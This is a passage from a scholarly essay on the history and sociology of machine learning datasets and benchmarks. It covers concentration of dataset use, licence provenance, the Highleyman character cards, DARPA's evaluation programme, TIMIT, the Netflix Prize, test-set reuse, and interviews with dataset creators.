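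The survey's figures are also inconsistent. The numbers of datasets in the four periods add up to 120, not 133. For the last period, Raji and Fried report 45 datasets averaging 75,726 people each, or 3.4 million in total, yet one of those datasets alone contains 14.4 million. They must have left that dataset out of the average. Such errors are far too small to overturn the finding that datasets grew, but they make finer comparisons between periods unreliable.

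Raji and Fried surveyed only datasets that were available online, so the survey omits private collections like Facebook's and probably some older ones that have disappeared. They found that many older emotion datasets came from psychology and that computer scientists later used them to evaluate models. JAFFE's path from a perception experiment to a benchmark was evidently not unusual.

### Measuring concentration

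A paper that introduces a dataset shows what its creators hoped it would be used for. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton, Hanna et al., 2021) examines which datasets researchers actually use, with data from Papers With Code, a website on which volunteers and software recorded the datasets that appear in each paper. Its analysis of concentration in dataset use covers 26,691 papers and 2,063 datasets, grouped into 133 tasks such as sentiment analysis. It counts each appearance of a dataset in a paper as one use, for a total of 49,008.

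For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. It is 0 if researchers use all the datasets equally and approaches 1 if they use only one. The formula is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2n²x̄),

where xᵢ is the number of uses of dataset i, n is the number of datasets and x̄ is the average number of uses. Because G comes out too low when n is small, the team multiplied it by n ÷ (n − 1).

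In an imaginary task, researchers have used four datasets 13, 3, 3 and 1 times, an average of 5. The differences between the six pairs are 10, 10, 12, 0, 2 and 2, which add up to 36. The double sum counts each pair twice, so it is 72. G is then 72 ÷ (2 × 16 × 5), or 0.45, and the correction raises it to 0.60.

Koch and colleagues found that the median for real tasks in 2020 was also 0.60. After allowing for the size and age of each task, they estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. The rise was smaller in language processing, though its size there depended on how they set up the statistical model.

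The same distribution can look less uneven on another scale. As a check, the team used the evenness score that IBM's researchers had applied to faces, on which 1 means perfectly even use. The median was 0.69, which the team calls fairly high, and the imaginary task scores 0.72. Evenness also fell over the period, so the trend doesn't depend on the choice of measure.

A rising Gini can mean either that researchers are concentrating on a favourite dataset or that creators are making datasets that hardly anyone adopts. For example, if someone adds a fifth dataset to the imaginary task and one paper uses it, the corrected coefficient rises from 0.60 to 0.62, although nobody has switched to the most popular dataset. Both explanations may be true, since Koch and colleagues found that most communities create plenty of datasets but use the new ones less.

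Fields with similar Gini coefficients can differ greatly in how much they rely on their most popular datasets. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026), which covers 152 papers on general-purpose models for satellite images and other geographic data, reports a Gini of 0.51, not far below the median in Koch's study. But those papers used 401 benchmarks, and the top three accounted for only 10.6 per cent of all evaluations, whereas one dataset accounts for 65 per cent in the imaginary task. The complaint here is that researchers share too few benchmarks. About a third of the papers used none of the ten most popular, which makes the models hard to compare.

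A list of the most-used datasets is therefore a useful supplement. Communications of the ACM's *Competition Makes Big Datasets the Winners* reports that just eight datasets in the Koch study appeared more than 500 times each, while most appeared in fewer than ten papers. The eight were ImageNet, MNIST, COCO, CelebA, KITTI, Cityscapes, SQuAD and Penn Treebank. Researchers clearly used ImageNet much more than most datasets, so its history is a good guide to the few that dominate a field but not to the thousands of others.

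Papers With Code also has gaps. Koch and colleagues looked there for 46,774 papers from ten leading conferences and found 58.9 per cent of them, though these had received 89.3 per cent of the citations. Coverage rose from 38.9 per cent for papers from 2015 to 68.8 per cent for papers from 2020, and the measured concentration rose over the same years. The missing papers seem to have had little influence, but they may also have been the most likely to use obscure datasets.

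*LAND* (2026) uses citations to study datasets in neuromorphic engineering, which models computing on the nervous system, and finds that most papers in this field, too, cite a small subset of the datasets. Citations are a less exact measure of dataset use than recorded uses, because some papers introduce a dataset alongside a more important contribution, and later authors may be citing them for that contribution.

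### Borrowed datasets and the institutions behind them

Koch and colleagues also compared the task for which creators made a dataset with the tasks for which others used it. For each task they calculated the share of papers that used datasets borrowed from other tasks, and the share of its datasets that creators had made for that task. The medians were:

| Field | Papers using borrowed datasets | Datasets made for the task |
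|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| Language processing | 27.4% | 76.0% |
| General methods | 74.1% | 52.6% |

In computer vision, most papers use datasets borrowed from other tasks, even though most tasks have more datasets of their own than borrowed ones. Image generation is an extreme case, as only 7.49 per cent of its papers used a dataset made for that task. This fits the preference for universality that Scheuerman and colleagues found in creators' papers, since presenting a dataset as general encourages people to use it for anything. The low rate of borrowing in language processing shows that heavy borrowing isn't inevitable in machine learning.

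The figures from Papers With Code combine two practices. Some researchers add new labels to an old dataset to fit it to a new task, while others reuse it unchanged. The second group is more likely to inherit categories that don't suit the new task.

To find out where popular datasets come from, the team credited each one to the institution of its last author. Twelve institutions accounted for more than half of 43,140 uses. When the team relaxed its rules for counting a use, nine institutions accounted for more than half, with Princeton first and Stanford second. Princeton probably ranks first largely because of ImageNet, since Li, the last author of the 2009 ImageNet paper, worked there when the project began. Communications of the ACM credits ImageNet to a team at Stanford, where she later moved. A different rule for crediting datasets might therefore change the ranking of individual institutions,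 though the overall concentration would probably remain.

Funding is another indication of who shapes a field. Of the eight leading datasets in face recognition, four were funded only by companies, the US military or the Chinese government, and these four accounted for about a third of all uses. One of them was MS-Celeb-1M, which Microsoft withdrew in 2019 after the *Financial Times* found that people in it hadn't given permission. Communications of the ACM reports that a workshop used a reduced version almost six months later. A count of uses can therefore include work done after a dataset's creators withdrew it.

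### Tracing licences and sources

Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video*, audited 3,916 public datasets dating from 1990 to 2024. Many datasets lose their documentation as they pass from one person to another, so the auditors traced each one by hand through code repositories, websites and papers to its original sources. Of all the counts, this comes closest to what Foucault meant by descent, because it traces a single object back to many ancestors.

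The audit shows that someone who reads only a dataset's licence can miss restrictions that come from its sources. By volume, creators had released 21 per cent of the text, 26 per cent of the speech and 33 per cent of the video under licences that forbid commercial use. Yet 99.8 per cent of the text, 78 per cent of the speech and 99 per cent of the video carried such a restriction from at least one source. Text often came from a commercial model whose owner forbids people to use its output to build competitors, and speech and video often came from websites with restrictive terms. It is uncertain whether courts would enforce all these terms.

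Longpre and colleagues also found that the number of countries and languages in public datasets had grown, but the distribution of data among them had hardly changed. The Gini coefficients for geography and language stayed above 0.7, with no significant improvement since 2013. North American and European organisations supplied 93 per cent of the text, while African and South American organisations supplied less than 0.2 per cent of the material in each medium. For speech, they had deliberately added datasets in less common languages, so a sample based on popularity alone might look even more unequal.

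Developers use the text datasets after a language model's initial training, to teach it to follow instructions or match people's preferences. The findings therefore don't describe the much larger collections used in initial training. Even for the datasets studied, the origins sometimes can't be fully traced. The creators of 15 per cent of the datasets with machine-generated text used ChatGPT to help produce them but didn't state which version.

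### Benchmarks for language models

The same questions now arise for the benchmarks that developers use to present new language models. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, started from a public list of 248 benchmarks, of which 134 met their conditions for open papers, code and data. They gave each benchmark a score for authority based on citations and on stars, a kind of bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub:

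a = log(1 + citations) + 0.25 × log(1 + stars).

They divided each score among the institutions of the benchmark's authors and found a Gini coefficient of 0.89. Three countries produced 83 per cent of the benchmarks, even though more than 150 organisations had released models by then.

The 0.89 is not directly comparable with Koch's figures. The logarithm shrinks large differences, so 10,000 citations count for about twice as much as 100. Cebrian and colleagues also asked a language model to name each author's institution from the paper's title and year, and did not merge different spellings of the same name. Errors in the institution names would directly affect the Gini, and nobody can tell from the result how many there were.

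The two teams also judge similar patterns differently, and neither judgement follows from the coefficient. Koch and colleagues say that concentration lets a few wealthy institutions shape research, though they grant that some concentration is healthy. Cebrian and colleagues stress that shared benchmarks help a growing number of developers compare their models, but they also mention the danger of getting stuck with old benchmarks.

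Developers' own reports show a similar reliance on a few tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists eleven commercial releases between April 2025 and March 2026. Developers tested eight of them on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, or its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. When they tested for social bias, BBQ was either the only bias benchmark they used or one of two.

Such habits can change quickly. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer reported MMLU. One likely reason is that several leading models had scored above 90 per cent, so the test could no longer distinguish them well. Developers may also drop a test to save money or to make a model look better. A missing score, like a missing statement about annotators' pay, is therefore consistent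 with several motives.

Dataset creators also borrow single questions. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found 285 pairs of practically identical questions in different English benchmarks, nearly all of them exact copies. About 80 of the pairs linked MMLU with MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Such a match shows that the two questions have a common ancestry, but not which was copied from the other or whether both came from an older source.

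### Why one dataset wins

The counts fit several answers to Denton and colleagues' question of how a benchmark gains authority. Koch told Communications of the ACM that much of the attention to popular datasets revolves around competitions, which make progress easy to see. In the paper, he and his colleagues also mention the high cost of making a large dataset and the credit that researchers gain from using a familiar one. Any of these would produce the same skewed distribution. Cebrian and colleagues simulated the growth of benchmarks and found that concentration fell as more new ones entered, but a simulation can't establish whether this happened in practice.

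The counts also leave out most of the alternatives that were tried or considered. Koch and colleagues excluded datasets that only their creators had used. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports by major developers, but kept only those that appeared in at least five reports. That rule is sensible for studying how benchmarks lose their usefulness, but it removes the ones that developers tried once and dropped. None of these tables include plans that never became datasets. ImageNet is a single entry in them, which doesn't record the undergraduates its creators meant to hire or the algorithm they considered using.

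It is hard to separate the reasons researchers used a dataset after the fact. FERET, the most cited dataset in the face survey, was the largest resource of its kind when the US government released it, and officials promoted it with competitions and research funding. Its 8,126 citations don't show whether researchers chose it for the images, the competitions or the funding.

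## Archival histories of how benchmarks became standard

Old papers, committee minutes and participants' recollections can reveal more than citation counts about why researchers adopted a dataset, because some of them record what people wanted from it before it was popular. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) uses mostly published sources of this kind to explain how machine learning researchers came to measure progress by scores on shared datasets. Orr and Kang call their account a genealogy and, borrowing Foucault's phrase, a "history of the present". It covers three episodes, roughly two decades apart. In their telling, a set of handwritten characters from around 1960 gave the field a community, a US government programme from the 1980s gave it a standard way of measuring progress, and a prize contest from the 2000s gave it a platform for competition.

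### Fifty alphabets on punch cards

In the late 1950s several American laboratories were trying to make computers read handwriting, and each tested its methods on characters it had collected itself. Nobody could tell whose method was best. Mendon-Plasek (2020), in *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning*, counts this inability to compare systems as one of two crises in pattern recognition, the field in which machine learning took shape. The other was that researchers could not say what made their field a discipline of its own. (Mendon-Plasek had published the 2016 call for histories of datasets under the name Plasek.)

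One of the methods came from the Sandia Corporation, where Woodrow Bledsoe worked before he tried to recognise faces in police mugshots. Bledsoe and Browning (1959), in *Pattern Recognition and Reading by Machine*, describe a grid of 10 by 15 photocells that registered a character as light and dark points. They paired the 150 cells at random, so each of the 75 pairs had four possible states. During training, the program recorded which states the pairs took for each letter. To read a new character, it counted how many pairs were in a state recorded for each letter, and chose the letter with the highest count. Bledsoe and Browning worked on letters and digits partly for "convenience", and used a 10 by 15 grid because one was immediately available.

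Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky at Bell Labs wanted to test character recognition methods systematically. They built a scanner and had 50 people write the 26 capital letters and ten digits, producing 1,800 characters. The scanner reduced each character to a 12-by-12 grid of black or white points and stored it on punch cards. Orr and Kang report that when Highleyman and Kamentsky ran Bledsoe and Browning's method on the cards, its accuracy fell from 78.4 per cent to 19.6 per cent.

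The fall does not prove the first figure was wrong. Bledsoe and Browning had only a handful of alphabets, and their own results for hand-printed characters ranged from 28 to 100 per cent, depending on the variant of the method and how many alphabets the program had learned. According to Hardt and Recht's (2021) machine learning textbook, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Bledsoe had expected much better numbers and asked for the cards, and Highleyman posted them to him. Bledsoe trained the program on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other ten, possibly the first time anyone had divided a dataset into a training set and a test set. After adjusting the method's settings, he got about 40 per cent of the characters right, twice Highleyman's figure. He thought good performance might need a thousand alphabets.

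To settle the argument, researchers therefore had to agree on how to use the characters as well as share them. Chao Kong Chow of the Burroughs Corporation adopted Bledsoe's division and got 58.3 per cent right, which readers could compare directly with Bledsoe's result. The dispute still seems to have continued in print. An online bibliography, the *‘Highleyman’s AI’ directory*, lists further comments by Highleyman and a paper by Uhr, "A Possibly Misleading Conclusion As to the Inferiority of One Method", both from 1961, and much more after that.

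In 1963, after he had left pattern recognition research, Highleyman offered the cards to anyone who would pay for copying and postage. He wrote that they might serve as an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard", and that a formal standard should be better thought out.

Highleyman's characters became a standard because they existed, other researchers had already published results on them, and Highleyman was willing to mail them out. The quality of the data can't explain their adoption. At the Stanford Research Institute, John Munson, Richard Duda and Peter Hart got the error down to 31.7 per cent with a much more elaborate method, then found that people misread 15.7 per cent of the same characters. They concluded that a usable grid needed at least 20 by 20 points.

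### The catalogue between the episodes

It is uncertain how standard the set of 50 alphabets became. Hardt and Recht searched citations and estimate that fewer than twenty copies ever circulated. Nagy (2010), in *Document Systems Analysis*, calls it the "most often used dataset ever" and counts more than 50 requests by August 1967. Both figures could be right, because a request did not necessarily lead to a copy and a citation search misses anyone who used the cards without publishing. But Nagy was closer to the events. In 1967 the IEEE's pattern recognition committee asked him to look into reference data, and he kept minutes of its meetings up to 1974.

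These minutes are the most archival source for this part of the history, and they cover years that Orr and Kang leave out. Nagy wrote to universities, manufacturers and government offices and reported a consensus that shared reference material was "long overdue". He proposed four arrangements, including working with the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST). The committee set up a subcommittee whose members included Chow and Munson, who had both worked with Highleyman's cards.

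Legal and logistical problems slowed progress. One company was reluctant to release its large collection to anyone but researchers, and a lawyer advised that the IEEE could not restrict the data to them. Different computers could not read each other's tapes, so nobody could easily check that a tape matched its description. By May 1971, the datasets had been in transit between two IEEE offices for two months. The subcommittee resolved to obtain and advertise them so that it could "point to a significant milestone" in the committee's work. The advertisements began in January 1972 with six datasets. Buyers had ordered 20 copies by that June and 60 a year later, and by 1976 the catalogue listed ten datasets. One of them, Munson's set, contained 6,762 characters by 49 writers and another 2,999 by a single writer. It cost $116.75, or $75.75 for customers who sent their own tapes.

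Japan also built shared datasets. According to *The ETL Character Database*, a page by the Japanese national research institute AIST, the institute worked with an industry association, universities and private laboratories to compile nine datasets by 1984 for comparing character recognition methods. By Nagy's figures, the ninth has 607,200 character samples, 200 for each of 3,036 different characters. The datasets were sent out by mail, as Highleyman's cards had been.

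### Scores for funders who had lost trust

The second episode begins in 1969, when John Pierce of Bell Labs wrote in "Whither Speech Recognition?" that researchers were behaving like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers" and that "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour." Orr and Kang apply this criticism to artificial intelligence in general, but Pierce's subject was speech recognition, and the remedy also came from that field. In 1986 Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, revived funding for speech research on new terms, which later became known as the Common Task Framework.

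Under these terms, the sponsor defined a task in detail and set a numerical measure of success. NIST, which had no system of its own to promote, created and distributed the data and ran the evaluations. Every laboratory worked on the same task with the same data, and DARPA judged the programme by the scores.

At first, officials at other agencies objected to the testing programme, saying "You can not turn water into gasoline, no matter what you measure", and researchers complained that it was like being back in first grade. Orr and Kang explain its success with the historian Theodore Porter's argument that people turn to numbers when they need to cooperate but don't trust one another. A funder who could read a graph no longer had to rely on a researcher's word. *Datasets* quotes the computational linguist Kenneth Church, who makes the same point in Pierce's vocabulary when he calls the programme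 "glamour-and-deceit-proof". Church adds that researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

This explanation is convincing, but it relies heavily on sympathetic sources, including an article that Wayne co-wrote and Church's tribute to him. Funding also can't be the whole explanation, because some laboratories joined the evaluations without DARPA money. They may have found the tests useful, or thought it would look bad to stay away.

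A failure recorded in Nagy's slides helps to show that the framework also needed enough people who wanted to compete. In 1997 NIST, with the Defense Department as co-sponsor, planned a similar evaluation for scanned documents. The official backing and shared data were much as before. Developers of character recognition would convert pages of the *Federal Register*, a government gazette, into text, and developers of search systems would then search the results. NIST planned 2,000 pages for training and 10,000 for testing. It closed the project in 1998, reporting that an organised research community in character recognition "no longer exists" and that the remaining companies had little reason to take part. It later sold 4,711 of the page images as a dataset for $210.

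### Whose voices TIMIT recorded

Wayne's programme also paid for TIMIT, one of the oldest benchmarks in speech recognition, named after Texas Instruments and MIT. A prototype came out on CD-ROM in December 1988 and an improved version in October 1990. It contains about five hours of speech, with 630 speakers reading ten sentences each. Its creators divided it into training and test sets before releasing it, so everyone who bought the disc got the same division, whereas Bledsoe had chosen his own.

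The speakers were mostly employees of Texas Instruments, many of them new to the Dallas area, and about 70 per cent were men. The documentation sorts them into eight dialect regions, including "Army Brat" for people who had moved around. It lists 578 of the 630 speakers as White and 26 as Black. The creators also recorded a few people with foreign accents or what they called "extreme speech and/or hearing abnormalities", but left these recordings off the disc.

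TIMIT exists because of the funding, but its speakers were probably chosen for convenience, since a company can most easily record its own staff. The 26 Black speakers account for 260 of the 6,300 recordings, so a system that failed on every one of them could still score almost 96 per cent across the whole dataset. *Datasets* describes it as unsurprising that early speech recognition systems had racial biases. TIMIT's make-up is consistent with that history but doesn't prove that the dataset caused the biases, since developers also used other data. Outsiders can calculate the share of recordings by Black speakers only because TIMIT's thorough documentation includes details about its speakers.

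Speech recognition was already decades old when DARPA's programme began. *Datasets* dates its roots to the early twentieth century and cites *Vocal Features: From Voice Identification to Speech Recognition by Machine* (2019), by the historians Xiaochang Li and Mara Mills. On that longer view, DARPA's programme changed how researchers judged an existing line of work rather than starting a new one.

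### A winning system that Netflix did not use

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered a million dollars to anyone who could beat the accuracy of its film recommendation system, Cinematch, by 10 per cent. It released about 100 million ratings, on a scale of one to five stars, that 480,189 customers had given to 17,770 films. In a table with a row for each customer and a column for each film, these ratings would fill only slightly more than 1 per cent of the 8.5 billion cells. Netflix withheld about three million other ratings for contestants to predict, and used half for a public leaderboard during the contest and half to decide the winner.

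According to Orr and Kang, the contest drew over 50,000 participants from 186 countries, in about 40,000 teams. Hardt and Recht count 44,014 submissions from 5,169 teams. The larger figure may include teams that registered but never submitted anything. Both the money and the data attracted people, because companies seldom let outsiders see data on this scale. The format also helped, since *Datasets* points out that contestants could do well without knowing anything about films or the people who watch them.

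In June 2009 a team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos passed the 10 per cent mark with a combination of 104 algorithms. Netflix paid the prize but never used the system, because its engineers judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the work. Netflix had also begun streaming in 2007 and could now see what people watched, where they paused and whether they finished, so predicting the stars a customer would give a film mattered less than when the contest began.

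For Orr and Kang, this shows how a leaderboard can come to define success while leaving out cost and usefulness. That is a fair criticism of the winning system, but *Datasets* credits the public contest with establishing the value of matrix factorization, a technique that describes each customer and each film by a few numbers and predicts a rating from how well they match. By 1998, researchers had proposed it for film recommendation, but after eight years of separate papers it was still unclear whether it beat the usual methods. Contestants settled the question by running both on the same ratings.

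Orr and Kang don't cover how Netflix's second contest, announced in August 2009, ended. Netflix had replaced customers' names with numbers in the data for its first contest, but Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov identified some of them by matching their ratings with reviews posted under real names on the film site IMDb. Netflix cancelled the second contest after class action lawsuits and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission. The format continued at Kaggle, a company founded in April 2010, which ran hundreds of such contests for other organisations and was bought by Google in 2017.

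### Why shared benchmarks work

This history doesn't show that benchmarks measure badly. Hardt, who also co-wrote *Datasets*, and Recht begin with a reason to expect benchmarks to measure badly, then ask why they mostly don't.

Researchers use the same test set over and over, which can make its scores unreliable. If they fix k models in advance and test them on n fresh examples, the largest gap between a model's measured error and its true error is at most on the order of √(log k ÷ n). If they instead use earlier scores to design later models, the gap can grow to the order of √(k ÷ n). With 1,000 models and 10,000 test images, ignoring constant factors, the gap is about 0.03 for models fixed in advance and about 0.32 for models designed using earlier scores, which is large enough to make the scores worthless.

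Hardt and Recht describe a simple way to produce the larger gap on a task with two classes. Someone makes many models that guess at random, tests them all, keeps those that happened to score above half, and combines their predictions by vote. The combined model will score better than chance on that test set but not on any other data.

Researchers have checked whether this happens in practice by building new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, another image benchmark, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new images, by an amount equal to about five years of progress, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Hardt and Recht offer two partial explanations. Models tend to do well on the same examples, so they differ less than the worst case assumes. Researchers also tend to publish only when they beat the record by a clear margin,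 which limits how much they can learn about the test set from one another's scores.

*Datasets* also concludes that if even a careful copy of a test set shifts the scores this much, laboratories that each collect their own data can't compare their results at all. The fall from 78.4 to 19.6 per cent in the earliest episode may have been an extreme case of the same effect. Researchers could use Highleyman's cards to tell which of two methods read those 50 people's handwriting better, but not how well a method would read handwriting in general. For the same reason, *Datasets* recommends the common task approach to other sciences that have begun to use machine learning and now have trouble reproducing their results.

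This is a strong defence of using benchmarks to rank methods, but a weaker one of assuming that a ranking carries over to a different problem. *Datasets* gives a counterexample. In the 1990s, support vector machines did about as well as neural networks on NIST's handwritten digits, which was one reason interest in neural networks declined. The advantage of neural networks became clear only on newer benchmarks such as ImageNet.

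The defence also takes the task as given. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (Wagstaff, 2025) uses information about who wrote each NIST digit to assemble whole numbers in one person's handwriting, like those in a postcode or on a cheque. Classifiers that do well on single digits may do poorly on these numbers. Bledsoe and Browning had seen the importance of context in 1959, when their program's accuracy on handwritten letters rose from 60 per cent to over 94 per cent in a version that used it. Researchers working with a dataset of isolated characters have no reason to pursue that result. When most researchers in a field use the same few datasets, such an omission can last for decades.

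### Three episodes in a line

Orr and Kang say that their three cases are not the whole history of benchmarking, and that they chose each one because it marks a shift towards present practice. They also describe the cases as a "progression" in which community and standardization served as the foundations for competition. This fits poorly with the term genealogy, since Foucault objected to histories that lead step by step to the present.

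Orr and Kang show that much happened by accident within each episode. Highleyman did not set out to make a standard, and Netflix changed its business halfway through its own contest. Their history is weaker on the links between episodes. They offer no evidence that Wayne knew of Highleyman's cards or that Netflix took anything from DARPA. Hardt and Recht write that by the late 1980s, when benchmarks became common in machine learning, hardly anyone remembered the cards. If so, the first episode resembles the later ones but did not lead to them.

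The three stages also overlap more than the sequence suggests. Highleyman and Bledsoe were already competing over accuracy scores around 1960. The IEEE committee was trying to standardize data in 1967, and considered the same government agency that DARPA turned to nearly twenty years later. Orr and Kang chose cases that led towards the present, so they had no reason to include the document evaluation that NIST abandoned in 1998, although it is some of the best evidence that benchmarking did not have to spread everywhere.

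Benchmarking in machine learning itself has at least one other source. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, began putting datasets online because he wanted to compare his methods with a popular rival and thought it "ridiculous" that nobody had provided such a service. His collection became the UCI Machine Learning Repository, which was easy to use and spread quickly. By 1995 a speaker at one of the field's main conferences complained that it let people publish dull papers about tiny improvements. Aha started within about a year of Wayne, without a distrustful funder or a prize to prompt him.

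In *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, Mendon-Plasek (2023) observes that historians have written little about machine learning within pattern recognition before the 1980s, and describes the work of the early 1950s as a "contingent arrangement of practices". A history along these lines would follow particular practices and the people who carried them, even where they lead away from today's leaderboards.

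The division into training and test sets may be one practice the field inherited from work on Highleyman's cards, even if the cards have been forgotten. Bledsoe used it on the cards, Chow copied it, and Highleyman wrote the first formal study of it. Duda and Hart, who had also worked with the cards, warned in their 1973 textbook against testing a program on the examples used to design it, and against refining it through repeated tests on the same data. Hardt and Recht model the opening chapters of their own textbook on Duda and Hart's.

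## Interviews with dataset makers and observation of their work

A paper that introduces a dataset describes what its creators finished and rarely mentions the plans they dropped or the arguments they had. If the creators are still alive, a historian can ask them about these. A few researchers have also watched people working on a dataset before anyone knew how the project would turn out.

### Settling on a ground truth

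*We get the algorithms of our ground truths* (Jaton, 2017) describes one such project at a computational photography laboratory in a European technical institute. Jaton, a doctoral student in the social sciences, spent two years there from November 2013. The article covers the first eight months, when two computer science students and a postdoctoral researcher tried to write a new algorithm for saliency detection, or finding the parts of a picture that first attract attention. Jaton recorded their weekly meetings in the cafeteria.

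A saliency algorithm depends on a "ground truth", a dataset of pictures on which people have already marked the right answers. No such dataset existed for ordinary photographs until 2007, because people notice different things in the same picture. That year Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by asking only for the one object that stands out most. From some 130,000 web images they chose 20,840 that seemed to contain only one such object. Three people each drew a rectangle around the object in every picture, and the researchers kept the roughly 13,000 pictures in which the rectangles had at least 80 per cent of their pixels in common. Nine other people then drew rectangles on 5,000 of these, and the average of the nine became the right answer.

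Liu's team dropped more than a third of its hand-picked pictures because three people disagreed about them. Someone who opened only the finished files would see agreement almost everywhere, and might well conclude that the creators thought the answers were obvious.

Later researchers kept this definition of the problem and corrected details. For instance, scoring against rectangles can give an exact algorithm a worse score than a crude one. Precision is the share of the pixels marked by the algorithm that belong to the target, and recall is the share of the target's pixels that the algorithm marked. If the target is a rectangle of 100 pixels and the object fills 60 of them, an algorithm that traces the object perfectly has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.6. An algorithm that marks the whole rectangle scores 1 on both. In 2008, Wang and Li therefore traced the outlines of the objects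 in 300 of Liu's pictures. This is descent in Foucault's sense, and it is unusually easy to document because the pictures passed from one dataset to the next.

The team in Jaton's laboratory wanted to redefine the problem of saliency detection. They thought an algorithm should treat faces as salient, cope with the cluttered pictures people actually take, and rank several things in a picture by importance. No existing dataset had answers of that kind, so they had to make one. Crowdwork had become easy to buy since 2007, and with many opinions about each picture they could calculate a scale of importance instead of a yes or no.

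By December the team had chosen 800 images, mostly from Flickr, of which 632 showed faces. At one meeting a student objected to a basketball photograph because some of the players were famous, and people might pick out a face just because they knew it. The team also considered having crowdworkers trace outlines. Another student expected "a very sloppy job" or one that was too slow and expensive, so the workers drew rectangles instead. The same student called the choice of what stands out "a really fuzzy decision" but thought nobody would dispute where a tree ends.

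Thirty crowdworkers started on the pictures in January 2014, at a cost of about $950. The team overlaid all the rectangles for each picture and used a standard formula to keep the regions where enough of them overlapped. They then spent a week tracing the objects in those regions by hand, and gave each object the average score of its region. They designed their algorithm on 250 of the pictures and tested it on the rest, where it did better than the published algorithms they compared it with.

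In June the reviewers for a major conference rejected the paper, mainly because the team had tested the algorithm only on its own dataset. A student told Jaton the same day that the other datasets had hardly any faces and always "a bird or something like this" in the centre, so testing on them made no sense. Jaton's explanation is that the older algorithms would have scored better on the datasets they had come from. A year later the team sent the same algorithm and dataset to a smaller conference, now presenting the dataset as the main contribution, and won a prize for the best short paper.

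The team originally wanted to build an algorithm and shifted the emphasis to the dataset after a rejection that no publication mentions. A historian who had only the prize-winning paper would probably assume that the team had set out to build a dataset.

Jaton concludes that nobody can rank two algorithms designed on ground truths with different targets. This seems too strong, since the team could have tested every algorithm on pictures with and without faces and reported the results separately, as one reviewer suggested. Jaton also took part in the work he was observing. He helped select the images, and in one of the recorded meetings he answers a question about how well the selection is going. An ethnographer also has to pick a team before anyone knows whether its dataset will matter, and so is unlikely to observe the making of the next ImageNet.

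### What creators remember

Interviewers can start from influential datasets. For *The social construction of datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) looked for the most cited recent datasets and interviewed 18 creators by teleconference between July and September 2022. Two-thirds of the interviews were with people in the United States, and most of the creators worked at universities or non-profit organisations. Their datasets included Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages; C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl that a Google team made to train a language model; and IKEA Assembly, which shows people putting furniture together.

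Many of the creators began by asking how large a dataset they could get. McAuley, who collected a dataset of Amazon reviews, remembered wondering about "the biggest possible dataset of that category". The size then made it hard for them to know what their datasets contained. One of C4's creators said that at some point a dataset becomes too large to audit, especially by hand. Orr and Crawford found that creators rarely looked at the data they had gathered.

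Shortages of money, time and staff explain other features of datasets. Gould, one of the creators of IKEA Assembly, wanted it to include as many women as men, but the team was short of time and money and kept everything it had already recorded, so men are overrepresented. At Common Crawl, Nagel was the only person with the technical skill to collect and prepare the data, and did only the tasks that took little time. Other creators mentioned conference deadlines and the fear that a rival was working on something similar.

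C4's creators used a public list of obscene words to try to remove pornography. They left the list unchanged because editing it would have meant "putting our own beliefs about what is and isn't bad" into the dataset. The filter removed a disproportionate amount of health information for gay and transgender readers and of text in minority dialects of English. One creator now calls it "very poor and boneheaded". Google's lawyers let the team publish instructions for rebuilding the dataset from public sources, but not the dataset itself.

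The interviews also offer a new explanation for what dataset papers leave out. Zamir, who worked on two computer vision datasets, said that authors who are frank about a dataset's limitations get rejected more often, because reviewers "would just look at limitations and copy-paste into a review". *Do Datasets Have Politics?* interprets creators' silence about care as a sign of what the discipline values. That may still be right about the discipline, but an author may also stay silent to avoid rejection. The interviews support the count on the order of priorities. Gould's team put cost ahead of gender balance, and McAuley said of consent and privacy that "we haven't thought much about them".

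McAuley also commented on how public datasets reach companies, for which Denton and colleagues had offered little evidence. Amazon employees wrote to him with questions about his dataset of Amazon reviews. He thought they were probably using it while they waited for permission to use the company's data, but this is only his impression.

Such accounts are less credible when the speaker gains by them. Creators often said that lawyers or users were responsible, and one told Orr and Crawford that "there was not much degree of freedom". That may be true, but someone who wanted to avoid blame would say the same. The remarks about the filter and about consent are more credible because they reflect badly on the speakers. Orr and Crawford also read licences, description files and publications alongside the interviews, and the same kind of check made Lyons's testimony about JAFFE convincing. However,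 they don't report how many of the 18 made each point, and employees of private companies were generally reluctant to talk.

*Building Better Datasets* (2024) draws on the same interviews and turns some of what the creators learned from failure into practical advice. Its seven recommendations include stating clearly what a dataset is for and where it falls short. Zamir's experience with reviewers suggests why few creators do this unprompted.

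### Annotators and their clients

Dataset creators can seldom say much about how annotators understood the work. To find out, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) did several weeks of fieldwork at two annotation companies in June and July 2019 and interviewed 24 annotators, managers and computer vision practitioners for *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*. The company in Buenos Aires employed about 200 people, mostly young and from very poor neighbourhoods, and paid them the legal minimum wage of $1.70 an hour. The company in Sofia had three salaried employees and paid about 60 freelancers, nearly all of them refugees from the Middle East, by the picture.

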